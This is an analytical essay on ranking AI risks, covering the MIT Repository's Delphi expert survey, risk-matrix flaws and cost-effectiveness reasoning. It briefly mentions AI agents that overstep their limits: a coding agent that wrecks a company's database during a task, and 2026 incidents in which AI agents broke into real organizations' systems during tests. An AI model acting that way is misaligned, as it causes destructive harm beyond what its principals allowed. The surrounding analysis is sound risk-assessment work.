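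Hickman's *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) defends probabilities partly as a way to hold people accountable, since others can see who has been right about AI progress. It is a direct reply, written while she worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus. Murray and colleagues similarly hope that published numbers will let experts pinpoint where they disagree. A critic who thinks there are 40 relevant ransomware groups, not 10, can change that figure and see the expected losses rise fourfold, which she couldn't do with a rating of "high". This works much better for a pathway than for a bare figure like 3%, which has no parts to change. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, so the two sides are closer on this than the title of the essay suggests.

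Their argument is most convincing for extinction and much less so for catalog entries with a track record, such as fraud and ransomware. Even for those entries, ranges can be very wide. SaferAI's ransomware result spans a factor of about 200, so the rule of abstaining beyond two orders of magnitude would exclude it.

But a range that wide can be enough for some decisions. A doctoral researcher, commenting on Gary Marcus's newsletter, proposed starting from the decision and asking what probability would change it. The invented cyberattack would cause a $10 billion loss, and the widest range for its probability is 0.002% to 7.2%. A measure that halved this probability would be worth its cost, for this risk alone, only if the probability were above a threshold, p*. If the measure costs $500 million, p* is 10%, so it isn't worth it even at the top of the range. If it costs $50,000, p* is 0.001%,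 so it is worth it even at the bottom. If it costs $5 million, p* is 0.1%, close to the best guess of 0.12%, and a government would have good reason to pay for a better estimate before deciding.

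## What happened when experts rated the MIT list

In the fall of 2025, 272 specialists estimated how likely the risks in the MIT Repository's 24 subdomains were to cause harm, and how much harm they would cause. They worked from a short definition of each subdomain and a general severity scale rather than questions about particular events, so each expert had to decide which events a heading like "competitive dynamics" covers. Their written comments show that they interpreted the headings differently.

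### How the survey worked

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, which is an anonymous survey repeated over several rounds. Between rounds, participants see the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known professor to sway the others. Sharing reasons can clear up disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently.

The experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team wrote to people in its database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, posted a public sign-up form and approached professional networks. It invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's suggestion, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. About 45% of the panelists who described their employer worked at universities.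 Only nine people worked at companies developing the most advanced AI.

Experts rated only the subdomains they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The average expert claimed to know about more than eight subdomains.

For each of these, the expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Suppose someone gave the levels 5, 15, 40, 30 and 10 points. That person thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the mean severity of the answer is

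0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.25.

Experts rated the risks on the MIT list twice, once for business as usual and once for a world with pragmatic mitigations, and the team averaged their answers for each subdomain.

The first round took place in September 2025. In the later rounds, in October and November, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and other people's comments, with summaries written by an AI system. The form was pre-filled with their own earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave a rating unchanged. 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

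The comments on misalignment show how the exchange could help. According to one of the AI-written summaries, some experts thought that AI systems have no real goals. Another expert objected that a coding agent that wrecks a company's database during a task is pursuing a goal in the sense that matters, even if it doesn't have goals the way people do. The two sides could now see that they meant different things by "goal", though they may still have disagreed about the danger.

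### The ratings

These are the five subdomains with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Subdomain | Raters | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
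| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 subdomains at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No subdomain fell below 5%. The experts judged that AI developers and governments are mainly responsible for dealing with the risks, while users and the public are the most exposed to them.

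The mean severities in the table differ by at most 0.05 points, so the order of the five carries almost no information. Their chances of catastrophe differ more, although the intervals overlap. These intervals show how much an average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for the experts being wrong as a group.

Even the count of 18 is uncertain. The interval for false information, one of the five most severe risks, starts at 8.9%, so a different sample might put it below 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing subdomains and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some of them across it.

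The team cautions that the catastrophes under the 18 headings are probably correlated. Some would be the same event under several headings. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen could count as a weapons risk and a dangerous capability, and could also count under competitive dynamics and governance failure if a hurried developer had released the model under weak laws. The team didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe. It would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the 18 risks were independent and exactly 10% each, and 10% if all 18 headings described the same catastrophe.

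### What the experts counted

Some experts thought AI was already causing catastrophic harm. The survey's scale counts a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which over five years comes to $20 billion a year. One expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that. Another comment, on fraud, said the same of AI-assisted scams, but the comments are anonymous and both may come from one person.

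Anyone who believed this and added up losses over the five years should have given catastrophe nearly all of the 100 points. But for weapons and cyberattacks, catastrophe got an average of 21%, so at most about a fifth of the raters gave it all 100. The others may have disagreed about the losses, or counted only single attacks, only the damage that AI adds, or mainly deaths.

Readers can't tell from the average which of these possibilities is right. Suppose 17 of the 84 raters put the probability of catastrophe at 100% because they thought the world had already passed the threshold, and the other 67 put it at 1%. The average would be 21%. It would also be 21% if all 84 expected a 21% chance of some terrible new attack. A government would mostly have found a dispute about how to add up losses in the first case, and wide agreement about a serious danger in the second.

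Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, while the typical expert's expected harm was around "substantial", the middle level. The averages put a lot of weight on both the middle levels and the top one, which the researchers interpret as a sign that experts are unsure how large the harm will be rather than whether it will happen. They may be right, but confident experts who disagree with each other would produce the same pattern. Their data are public, so others can check how far the individual answers support this interpretation.

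The low financial threshold affects other subdomains too. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion. That would count as a catastrophe on the survey's scale, even if society as a whole were flourishing. The engineers' loss would be worth preventing, but few people have it in mind when they read that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

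Experts also disagreed about how to rate a risk that leads to other risks. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, reasoning that weak oversight leads to other harms, such as autonomous weapons that threaten people far from the battlefield. Another gave lack of transparency only a low chance of causing harm, because its bad effects "are better captured by follow-on risks". Both approaches are defensible, but the ratings they produce can't be compared. An expert who consistently followed the second approach would have rated governance failure low too, even if they were very worried about autonomous weapons.

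The exchange of comments may have spread one of these approaches. After reading other people's reasons, one expert revised their ratings for competitive dynamics because many severe harms "can be traced back to" competition. That expert may have learned more about how races between developers cause accidents, or may have started counting harms that also belong to other subdomains. If many experts did the latter, that would help explain why competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity score.

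A high rating for competitive dynamics can still be useful. If slowing a race would make several kinds of disaster less likely, a government has a good reason to try.

### The effect of five levels

Splitting the 100 points evenly would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest averages in the survey. Partition dependence may have pulled the experts' answers toward that figure, but the team did not test for this, and the inference rests on experiments on other subjects.

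The averages themselves limit how large the effect can have been. In the simple formula used earlier for partition dependence, with five levels,

stated chance = 0.2λ + (1 − λ) × believed chance,

where λ again stands for the strength of the format's effect, from 0 to 1. Since nobody can believe in a chance below zero, the stated chance can't be lower than 0.2λ. The average for competitive dynamics with mitigations was 7%, so λ can't have been more than about 0.35 for those raters.

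Here is what the experts would have believed if the formula were right and λ were the same for every subdomain.

| Stated chance of catastrophe | Believed chance if λ = 0.2 | Believed chance if λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| 12% | 10% | 7.7% |
| 21.5% | 21.9% | 22.3% |

So the five levels would hardly have changed the highest figures, which are already near 20%, but they could have raised the lower ones a lot. If λ were 0.35, an average of 10% would represent a belief of less than 5%, and the number of subdomains reaching 10% would be considerably too high. The risks would also look more alike than the experts thought.

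Some experts may have had fewer than five levels in mind. One wrote that negligible and minor harm were hard to imagine because overreliance had already cost $10,000 in a single case, when lawyers relied on made-up citations. An expert who rules out the bottom two levels and splits the points evenly among the other three gives catastrophe 33%. For such experts, the format could have raised even the highest figures. But an expert on discrimination put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophe, so not everyone felt obliged to use the top level.

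The team could test this directly by giving half the experts the same five levels and the other half a version that splits "catastrophic" into several levels by number of deaths. If the second group gave the new levels a larger total than the first group gave the single "catastrophic" level, the format would explain at least some of the difference.

### Who did the rating

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Letting them choose their subdomains could add to this, since people often specialize in the dangers that worry them most.

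A different group of experts rated each subdomain. Environmental harm received one of the highest estimates for the chance of catastrophe with mitigations, 12%, but only 34 people rated it. Perhaps they know something about energy and water use that the other experts don't. Or people who study environmental harm may be more pessimistic about mitigations in general, and would have given any subdomain a high figure. When two subdomains have different raters, the gap between their average ratings reflects differences between the groups as well as between the risks.

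Most experts rated several subdomains, so the public data should allow a partial check. A researcher could, for example, compare environmental harm with cyberattacks using only the people who rated both. This would cancel out each person's general optimism or pessimism, though some pairs of subdomains would have few raters.

The team chose specialists because generalist forecasters would struggle to tell 24 technical subdomains apart, but it accepts that forecasters might give better-calibrated probabilities (and, going by earlier tournaments, lower ones). It describes the averages as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard under which 2% and 20% count as consistent. The question it cites from the forecasting site Metaculus also uses different thresholds (1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses). Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave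 AI catastrophes by 2030 a 0.01% to 0.35% chance, but those tournaments defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths, not 1 million. These comparisons therefore neither confirm nor refute the experts' numbers.

### What mitigations would change

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every subdomain by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The typical drop was 0.44 points, almost nine times the gap between the first and fifth risks in the table. The experts evidently had a clearer view of whether mitigations would help than of which of the top five risks was worst.

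Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think these risks are easier to reduce or that work on them is already under way. They add that these estimates may have fallen further because they started higher. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

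The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. Its high starting point doesn't fully explain the drop, because power centralization started slightly higher, at 18%, and fell only to 11%. The experts' comments suggest a reason for the difference. One expert thought developers could ease competition with a little coordination, for instance by forming a jointly owned insurance company and using it to police each other's safety. An expert on power centralization expected much less from mitigations, because the pragmatic ones target safety rather than competition, and antitrust cases move slowly.

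But some of the drop may come from how people adjust numbers. An expert on overreliance who lowered one estimate by about five percentage points wondered how much "cognitive bias" there was in choosing a round number. Experts rated both scenarios, and the second mentions efforts to reduce risk, which would put some pressure on almost anyone to give a lower figure. The drops were statistically significant for all 24 subdomains, which shows that the experts were consistent about the direction but not that they could estimate the size.

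The survey also isn't enough for a funder to decide what to pay for, because nobody asked the experts which measures would work or what they would cost. Saeri and colleagues say they based their priorities on perceived danger, not on a comparison of costs and benefits. They add that a moderate risk that is easy to fix and a catastrophic risk that nobody knows how to reduce might call for different approaches, such as restricting deployment in the catastrophic case.

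### The experts' top concerns

The team also asked all 272 experts to pick up to three subdomains, from the full list of 24, that most concerned them over the next five years. Because everyone chose from the same list, differences between groups of raters can't affect the result.

Of the experts, 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks in their top three, more than chose any other subdomain. Next came power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If every expert had picked three subdomains at random, each subdomain would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them. The leading risk was therefore chosen about twice as often as it would have been at random, but almost three-quarters of the experts left it out of their top three.

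Three of these five are also among the five most severe risks. But overreliance ranked 8th as a concern and only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field especially striking, or that they care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

The comments support the second explanation. One expert who chose overreliance described a slow erosion of people's judgment that would be very hard to reverse once schools, hospitals and governments depended on AI. The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including property damage and toxic content, but not lost skills or emotional dependence. Experts could pick overreliance as one of their three concerns without linking it to a harm on the scale, but to rate its severity they would have had to imagine how lost judgment might lead to deaths, financial losses or another listed harm.

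The UN's advisory body on AI had already surveyed experts' concerns in 2024, in the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. Questions about concern are quick to answer, and they can cover harms that are hard to measure in deaths or dollars. But nobody can later check whether the experts were right, because someone who says they are very concerned about disinformation hasn't predicted anything. The MIT team's probabilities come closer to being testable, although the headings are so broad that people might still argue in 2030 about whether a catastrophe had occurred.

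### Harm from AI and harm that involves AI

When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. He suggested that if they wouldn't change much, AI might not have increased the risks, but might have become associated with them because people now use it for almost everything.

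According to MIT FutureTech, the survey asked experts how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk. An expert could take that to mean all the harm in which AI plays a part or only the harm that AI adds. Suppose that criminals would steal $400 billion online over five years without AI and $430 billion with it, and that they use AI in half of the thefts. The $215 billion of losses involving AI would count as a catastrophe on the survey's scale, but the $30 billion that AI added would not.

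Several experts seem to have counted harm in the broader way. One said the risk of environmental damage was already severe without AI, though they thought AI adds significantly to it. Another, explaining a high rating for loss of consensus reality, mentioned deaths during the Covid pandemic, as well as trade wars and the war in Ukraine. AI-generated falsehoods may make such conflicts worse, but people fought wars over differing beliefs long before AI existed.

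Grilo's objection is much weaker for misalignment, since an AI system can't pursue its own goals in a world without AI. It is strongest for fraud, false information, inequality and environmental harm, which all existed long before AI. For those, the team could ask each expert for two probabilities, one for the world as it is and one for a world where AI had stopped advancing in 2020. The difference would be an estimate of how much AI adds to the risk. Experts would probably find the second world hard to imagine, but many must already have had some version of it in mind when they answered.

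The comparison with harm that would occur without AI also matters for how governments use the 10% figure. On its web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative argues that under most established risk management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" and require action. Saeri and colleagues make a similar argument, citing guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams. But an agency's limit for a dam applies to a definite event, the failure of that dam. The survey's catastrophes range from a million deaths to a year of lost wages in one profession, and some of these losses might occur even without AI.

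The dam comparison also needs the numbers to be more reliable than the team claims. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A widespread belief that catastrophe has a 10% chance is a good reason to investigate, and may be reason enough for precautions with few drawbacks, but it's a weaker reason for a ban with serious drawbacks, because there is no track record by which to judge the experts' forecasts.

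The ratings are also about a year old. The experts last gave them in November 2025, before the mid-2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real organizations' systems during tests. Those incidents might well have raised the ratings for misalignment, multi-agent risks and cyberattacks, but nobody can say by how much until the team asks the experts again.

### Did the ratings separate large risks from small ones?

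The ratings separate the risks only roughly, but they improve on a list with no ratings. The survey distinguishes the 18 subdomains at or above 10% from the six below it, and puts dangerous capabilities well ahead of false information on the chance of catastrophe. It also gives competitive dynamics more prominence than its few entries in the Repository would suggest.

But the differences are too small to guide a budget. Suppose someone divides money among the 24 subdomains in proportion to their chance of catastrophe with mitigations. The five highest have 12%, 12%, 12%, 11% and 11%, misalignment has 9%, competitive dynamics has 7%, and the other 17 each have between 5% and 10%. The total is between 159% and 244%, so dangerous capabilities would get between 4.9% and 7.5% of the money, compared with 4.2% under an even split.

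The survey was poorly suited to finding large differences between the subdomains. Besides the pull toward 20% and the overlap between headings, its top severity level is so broad that a proportional budget would give a $100 billion loss the same weight as the end of humanity. The subdomains may still pose similar dangers, in which case the critics of unweighted lists were wrong.

Several experts ran into that last limit. One suggested adding a level above "catastrophic", because the damage from wars and trade disputes can reach trillions of dollars. Another was more than 99.999% sure that AI systems can't suffer, but thought that if they could, people might instantly cause far more suffering than all the factory farming in history. On the survey's scale, that expert could record only a tiny chance of catastrophe, which would make the risk look like almost nothing to worry about.

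## How ratings become a ranking

The expert who was more than 99.999% sure that AI systems can't suffer would have given "AI welfare and rights" a mean severity of at most 1.00004 on a scale of 1 to 5, even if all the remaining probability was on catastrophe. But multiplying that tiny probability by the enormous suffering the expert imagined could have put the risk near the top of the list. The expert's beliefs are the same in both cases, so the rank depends on the rule for combining likelihood with severity.

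### Rules for combining likelihood and severity

Suppose a rater gives five severity levels the probabilities p₁ to p₅, which add up to 1, and the average harm at each level (in deaths, for instance) is h₁ to h₅. Three common rules are formulas:

- expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + p₄h₄ + p₅h₅
- mean score = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅
- probability of reaching level t or higher = pₜ + … + p₅

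A risk matrix works differently. It is a grid with likelihood categories on one side and severity categories on the other. The rater picks one category of each and reads the priority from the cell where they meet:

priority = cell(likelihood category, severity category).

MIT FutureTech uses two of these rules together in *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the survey results that plots each risk's mean score against its chance of substantial or worse harm. For example, if experts put 20% on negligible harm, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic, the mean score is 2.55 and the chance of at least substantial harm is 50%. According to the notes, risks in the upper right of the chart require immediate attention.

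The two axes overlap, because the mean score is itself a sum of such chances:

mean score = 1 + P(level 2 or higher) + P(level 3 or higher) + P(level 4 or higher) + P(level 5).

The score in the example is 1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 2.55. The chart's vertical axis is one of the terms added up in its horizontal axis, so multiplying the two, as the title seems to suggest, would count that term twice. All the terms also have equal weight, so one more percentage point of probability that harm exceeds "negligible" raises the score as much as one more point that it exceeds "severe".

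### How an average flattens risks again

Here are three invented risks, rated on the survey's scale and counting only deaths.

| Risk | Probabilities | Mean score | Chance of substantial or worse | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Certain to be level 3 | 3.0 | 100% | 1 to 99 |
| Y | Even chance of level 1 or level 5 | 3.0 | 50% | More than 500,000 |
| Z | 90% level 1, 10% level 5 | 1.4 | 10% | More than 100,000 |

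A catalog that printed mean scores would still hide large differences between risks. The mean score makes X and Y look equal, although Y's expected deaths are more than 5,000 times as high. On the MIT chart, X would sit directly above Y and so look more urgent. The score can also put risks in the wrong order. Z scores less than half as much as X but has at least a thousand times the expected deaths.

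The trouble comes from doing arithmetic on an ordinal scale, where sums and products have no defined meaning, as Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. The levels could just as well be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, one of the numberings he lists, and then Y would score 8.5 and X only 4. If they were 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, X would score 4 and Y 3.5. All these numberings keep the levels in the right order.

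Evenly spaced levels don't solve this. Suppose each level meant ten times as many deaths as the one below it. If a risk were equally likely to kill 10 people or a million, its average level would correspond to about 3,200 deaths, but its expected death toll would be about 500,000.

The mean score is steadier than expected deaths, though. Expected deaths depend almost entirely on the probability of the top level, which is probably the number experts know least about. If a careless expert moves one of the 100 points from negligible to catastrophic, expected deaths rise by at least 10,000, while the mean score rises by 0.04. But the mean is steadier only because it gives so little weight to the difference between a bad accident and a million deaths.

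If one risk is at least as likely as another to reach every level, it never ranks lower, whatever numbers someone assigns to the levels. A curator could rank such pairs without choosing a rule, and could state for which other pairs the ranking depends on one.

### Re-ranking the survey

Whether weapons and cyberattacks rank above competitive dynamics depends on the rule. The two tie on mean severity, but the chance of catastrophe is 4.4 percentage points higher for weapons and cyberattacks. For the means to tie, the chances of reaching levels 2, 3 and 4 must add up to about 4.4 points more for competitive dynamics. If every catastrophe killed exactly a million people, the gap in the chance of catastrophe would amount to 44,000 expected deaths, which the mean scores don't reflect.

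The table ranks seven subdomains by both rules, assuming business as usual. The figures for misalignment and governance failure are inferences from Saeri and colleagues, who report that misalignment's chance of catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points to 9% with mitigations and give a single range of 14% to 17% for competitive dynamics and governance failure.

| Subdomain | Place by mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Place by chance of catastrophe |
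|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Tied for 1st | 21.5% | 1st |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tied for 1st | 21.0% | 2nd |
| Power centralization | 4th | 18.0% | 3rd |
| Misalignment | Below 5th | About 17% | 4th or 5th |
| Competitive dynamics | Tied for 1st | 16.6% | 4th or 5th |
| Governance failure | Below 5th | About 14% | 6th |
| False information | 5th | 12.8% | 7th |

The last column ranks only these seven subdomains, so a subdomain could rank lower on the full list of 24. False information, for example, is among the five most severe risks by mean score but seventh at best by chance of catastrophe. Misalignment ranks higher by chance of catastrophe than by mean score.

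The team's summaries don't consistently follow either rule. The MIT AI Risk Initiative names dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization as the most severe risks, which fits the mean scores. The executive summary by Saeri and colleagues includes false information among its four highest-severity risks but leaves out competitive dynamics, although false information scores lower on both measures.

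The order by chance of catastrophe seems only partly reliable. A value of 17.5% would fit inside all five published 95% intervals, but overlapping intervals don't prove a tie. A better check compares the gap between two averages with that gap's margin of error. This assumes that the groups of raters are independent and that each interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average. The gap between weapons and competitive dynamics is 4.4 points, give or take about 8, so a new sample of experts could easily reverse it. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 points, give or take about 7, so it is probably real.

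This check separates only two of the ten pairs among the five risks. False information ranks below dangerous capabilities and, narrowly, below weapons. The difference from weapons might not remain after a correction for making ten comparisons. Many experts rated several subdomains, so the groups aren't really independent, and a proper check would require the raw data. For now, the four risks above false information are best treated as tied.

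Competitive dynamics ranks even lower in the scenario with pragmatic mitigations. Its chance of catastrophe there is 7%, and at least six subdomains have a higher chance, including environmental harm and inequality, neither of which is in the top five by mean severity. Competitive dynamics therefore ties for first under one reasonable rule and is seventh at best under another, although the same experts supplied both sets of numbers.

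### What risk matrices get wrong

Organizations that don't have full probability distributions often use a risk matrix. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analyzed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Many very different risks end up in the same cell. If someone sorted the MIT list's 1,725 entries into a five-by-five grid, the average cell would hold 69 of them, and the grid wouldn't rank the entries within a cell.

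A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example from Cox's work that uses a US military safety standard, MIL-STD-882C. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top frequency rating. An ounce counts as negligible severity, so the first machine gets medium priority, while 10 pounds counts as marginal or critical, so the second gets high priority. But the first machine spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much as the second.

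The matrix fails here because its top frequency category covers both one leak a week and 840 a week. An AI system that does slight harm in each of millions of conversations could get too low a priority for the same reason.

Cox's most damaging result is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for risks whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more common ones tend to be milder. For example, a grid might split probability and severity, each measured from 0 to 1, at one half. A risk below half on both gets low priority, and a risk above half on just one gets medium priority. Suppose the probability and severity of each risk add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.6 and severity 0.15 gets medium priority, and its expected harm is 0.09. A risk with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 gets low priority, but its expected harm is 0.14. Every medium-priority risk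 in this set has lower expected harm than every low-priority one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

AI risk catalogs probably have this pattern to some extent, since the harms that happen every day are mostly mild and nobody has yet seen AI kill a million people.

Better design can only partly fix a risk matrix. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proofs, starts from the modest requirement that every risk in the top category, red, be larger than every risk in the bottom category, green. Risks of equal expected harm lie along a curve that slopes downward across the grid, because a higher probability offsets a lower severity. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, such a curve would pass through both, and some green risks would be larger than some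 red ones. A matrix therefore needs at least three colors to meet the requirement.

Cox adds two more conditions. A small increase in probability and severity shouldn't take a risk straight from green to red, and, as far as the grid allows, risks of equal size should have the same color. These conditions allow only one coloring of a three-by-three grid. The low-probability row and the low-severity column are green, the cell for high probability and high severity is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

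Even this matrix can rank a larger risk below a smaller one. If the severity scale runs up to 1,000 deaths and both axes are divided into equal thirds, a 30% chance of 900 deaths (270 expected deaths) is green because the probability is under a third. A 35% chance of 350 deaths (about 123 expected deaths) is yellow. All the chances of catastrophe in the MIT survey would also be green on this grid. Narrower categories for low probabilities would avoid that problem, but lines of equal risk would still cut across the cells, so the matrix could still rank some risks in the wrong order.

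Talbot (2018), a risk management practitioner, argues that risk matrices keep a workshop on track, focus decision-makers on the highest priorities and present complicated data at a glance. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings from them. These benefits are plausible, but JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, summarizes a paper whose authors looked for published studies showing that risk matrices improve decisions and found none. The lack of studies doesn't show that the workshops were useless, but it does make the popularity of matrices weak evidence of how well they work.

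Some users of the grid don't multiply probability by impact. Glen Alleman, commenting on the Eight to Late post, described one such user, a crewed spaceflight program that defines the five levels of each axis in specific engineering terms for each class of risk. Its managers use the result to schedule work that will reduce the risk. The blog's author replied that this much effort makes sense for spaceflight, and that elsewhere people may settle for a quick, rough method.

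Krisper would rather abandon matrices. He recommends estimating a range for each quantity, simulating the outcomes, and plotting the probability that losses exceed each amount. SaferAI did roughly this for ransomware. Readers can then see the uncertainty that remains, whereas a matrix would have put the same risk in one colored square.

### Ranking by discussion

People can also rank risks without first choosing a formula. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) describe one way to do this, the Carnegie Mellon method, in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*. They criticized earlier rankings because the categories and attributes varied widely between exercises, the materials made it hard to compare risks on everything that mattered, and nobody had checked whether the results were valid or reproducible.

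Their test case was Centerville Middle School. Participants received a large chart that ranked 22 risks separately on each attribute. A risk could be near the top on one attribute and near the bottom on another, so participants had to decide how much each attribute should count. The MIT survey instead used the highest level reached by any kind of harm, a rule that settled much of that question before the experts began.

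People rank the risks both alone and in small groups. EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*, a page about a grant for this research, describes a plan to judge the method by how satisfied participants were with the rankings, how well individuals agreed, and how well separate groups agreed. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) examined validity and agreement with professional risk managers.

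A particularly useful test is to give two separate groups the same information and compare their rankings. Opposite rankings would mean that the order depends mostly on who did the rating. If the rankings are similar, the procedure is at least repeatable, although both groups could still be wrong for the same reason, such as a mistake in the chart. The MIT survey can't be checked this way because all its experts belonged to one panel and could read each other's comments. Next time, the team could split the experts at random into two panels that never see each other's answers. If competitive dynamics ranked first in one panel and eighth in the other, neither rank would be reliable enough to use in setting a budget.

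Discussion takes time, and a simple questionnaire may work just as well. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares a deliberative ranking of homeland security risks with a nationally representative survey. A similar comparison for AI could give two groups the MIT definitions but only one of them a day of discussion.

The method suits the Repository's 24 subdomains much better than its 1,725 entries. The subdomains form 276 pairs, which a group can cover fairly well by sorting and arguing, but the entries form almost 1.5 million.

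### From the largest risk to the first thing to do

A perfect ranking by size still wouldn't tell a government where to start. For that it needs to know how much harm each possible measure would prevent and what the measure would cost:

value for money = expected harm prevented ÷ cost.

The size of a risk limits how much harm a measure can prevent, but a measure may achieve only a small part of that.

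The two rankings can differ widely for a risk like competitive dynamics, which Slattery told MIT Sloan is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Suppose a race between developers kills nobody directly but contributes to three dangers, with expected deaths of 1,000 from weapons, 800 from accidents and 600 from misaligned systems. A $50 million program that cuts the deaths from weapons by 20% would save 200 lives. An agreement to slow the race that costs the same and cuts deaths from all three dangers by 10% would save 240.

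A ranking by direct deaths would put the race last, with none, even though slowing it is the better use of the money. Attributing all 2,400 deaths to the race would overstate the case for slowing it, because the race would look 2.4 times as large as the weapons risk while the agreement saves only 1.2 times as many lives as the weapons program. The ranking has to compare the measures by the lives they save, which doesn't require settling which deaths to count under which risk.

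The MIT survey has a rough substitute for the harm prevented, which is how far pragmatic mitigations would reduce the chance of catastrophe. Ranked by that reduction, competitive dynamics is back in a tie for first with dangerous capabilities among the reported figures. But the survey didn't cover costs, and a 10-point drop for $1 billion is much better value than the same drop for $1 trillion. Saeri and colleagues suggest another Delphi study, in which experts would rate possible mitigations on effectiveness and tractability. They also note that some measures have side effects or raise ethical problems, which a ratio of harm to cost would leave out unless someone counted them as costs.

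Combining the size of a risk and the ease of dealing with it in a single score can cause confusion. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for working out how the parts of a product might fail, engineers multiply a severity rank by other factors, including how easily someone could detect the fault, to get a "risk priority number". Krisper objects that good detection can greatly lower this number while the hazard stays the same. A funder looking for cheap improvements might instead want easy detection to raise the score, because a problem that is easy to spot may also be easy to fix. The engineer and the funder could use the same table if it had separate columns for size, cost and expected effect.

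Priorities also depend on who is setting them. A bank can't do much about an arms race between AI developers, however high that risk ranks, but it can test its own chatbot this week. A national government could try to negotiate an agreement between developers, and it would waste that opportunity if it spent the year testing chatbots.

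## Keeping ratings separate from the list

A bank and a national government can share a list of AI risks more easily than they can share a ranking. One proposal is to leave the list unweighted and publish ratings beside it, with the raters' names, the date and the assumptions. The compilers then don't have to vouch for anyone's numbers, and a critic who disagrees with a rating can publish another without compiling a rival catalog. This works only if each rating refers to a clearly defined item on the list and the list's readers know the ratings exist.

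### The MIT list and its ratings

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has roughly this arrangement. Its home page links separately to the Repository and to the results of the expert survey. As the project describes it, the Repository's database still has no field for likelihood or severity; the ratings are on the Priorities page.

The list and the ratings use the same 24 subdomains and definitions, so a reader who finds an entry under "Competitive dynamics" can look up the rating for that subdomain. But the experts didn't rate the 1,725 entries, and copying each subdomain's rating onto its entries would again hide the differences between them. For example, "Controversial Opinions" would get the same rating as the toxicity entry that covers self-harm.

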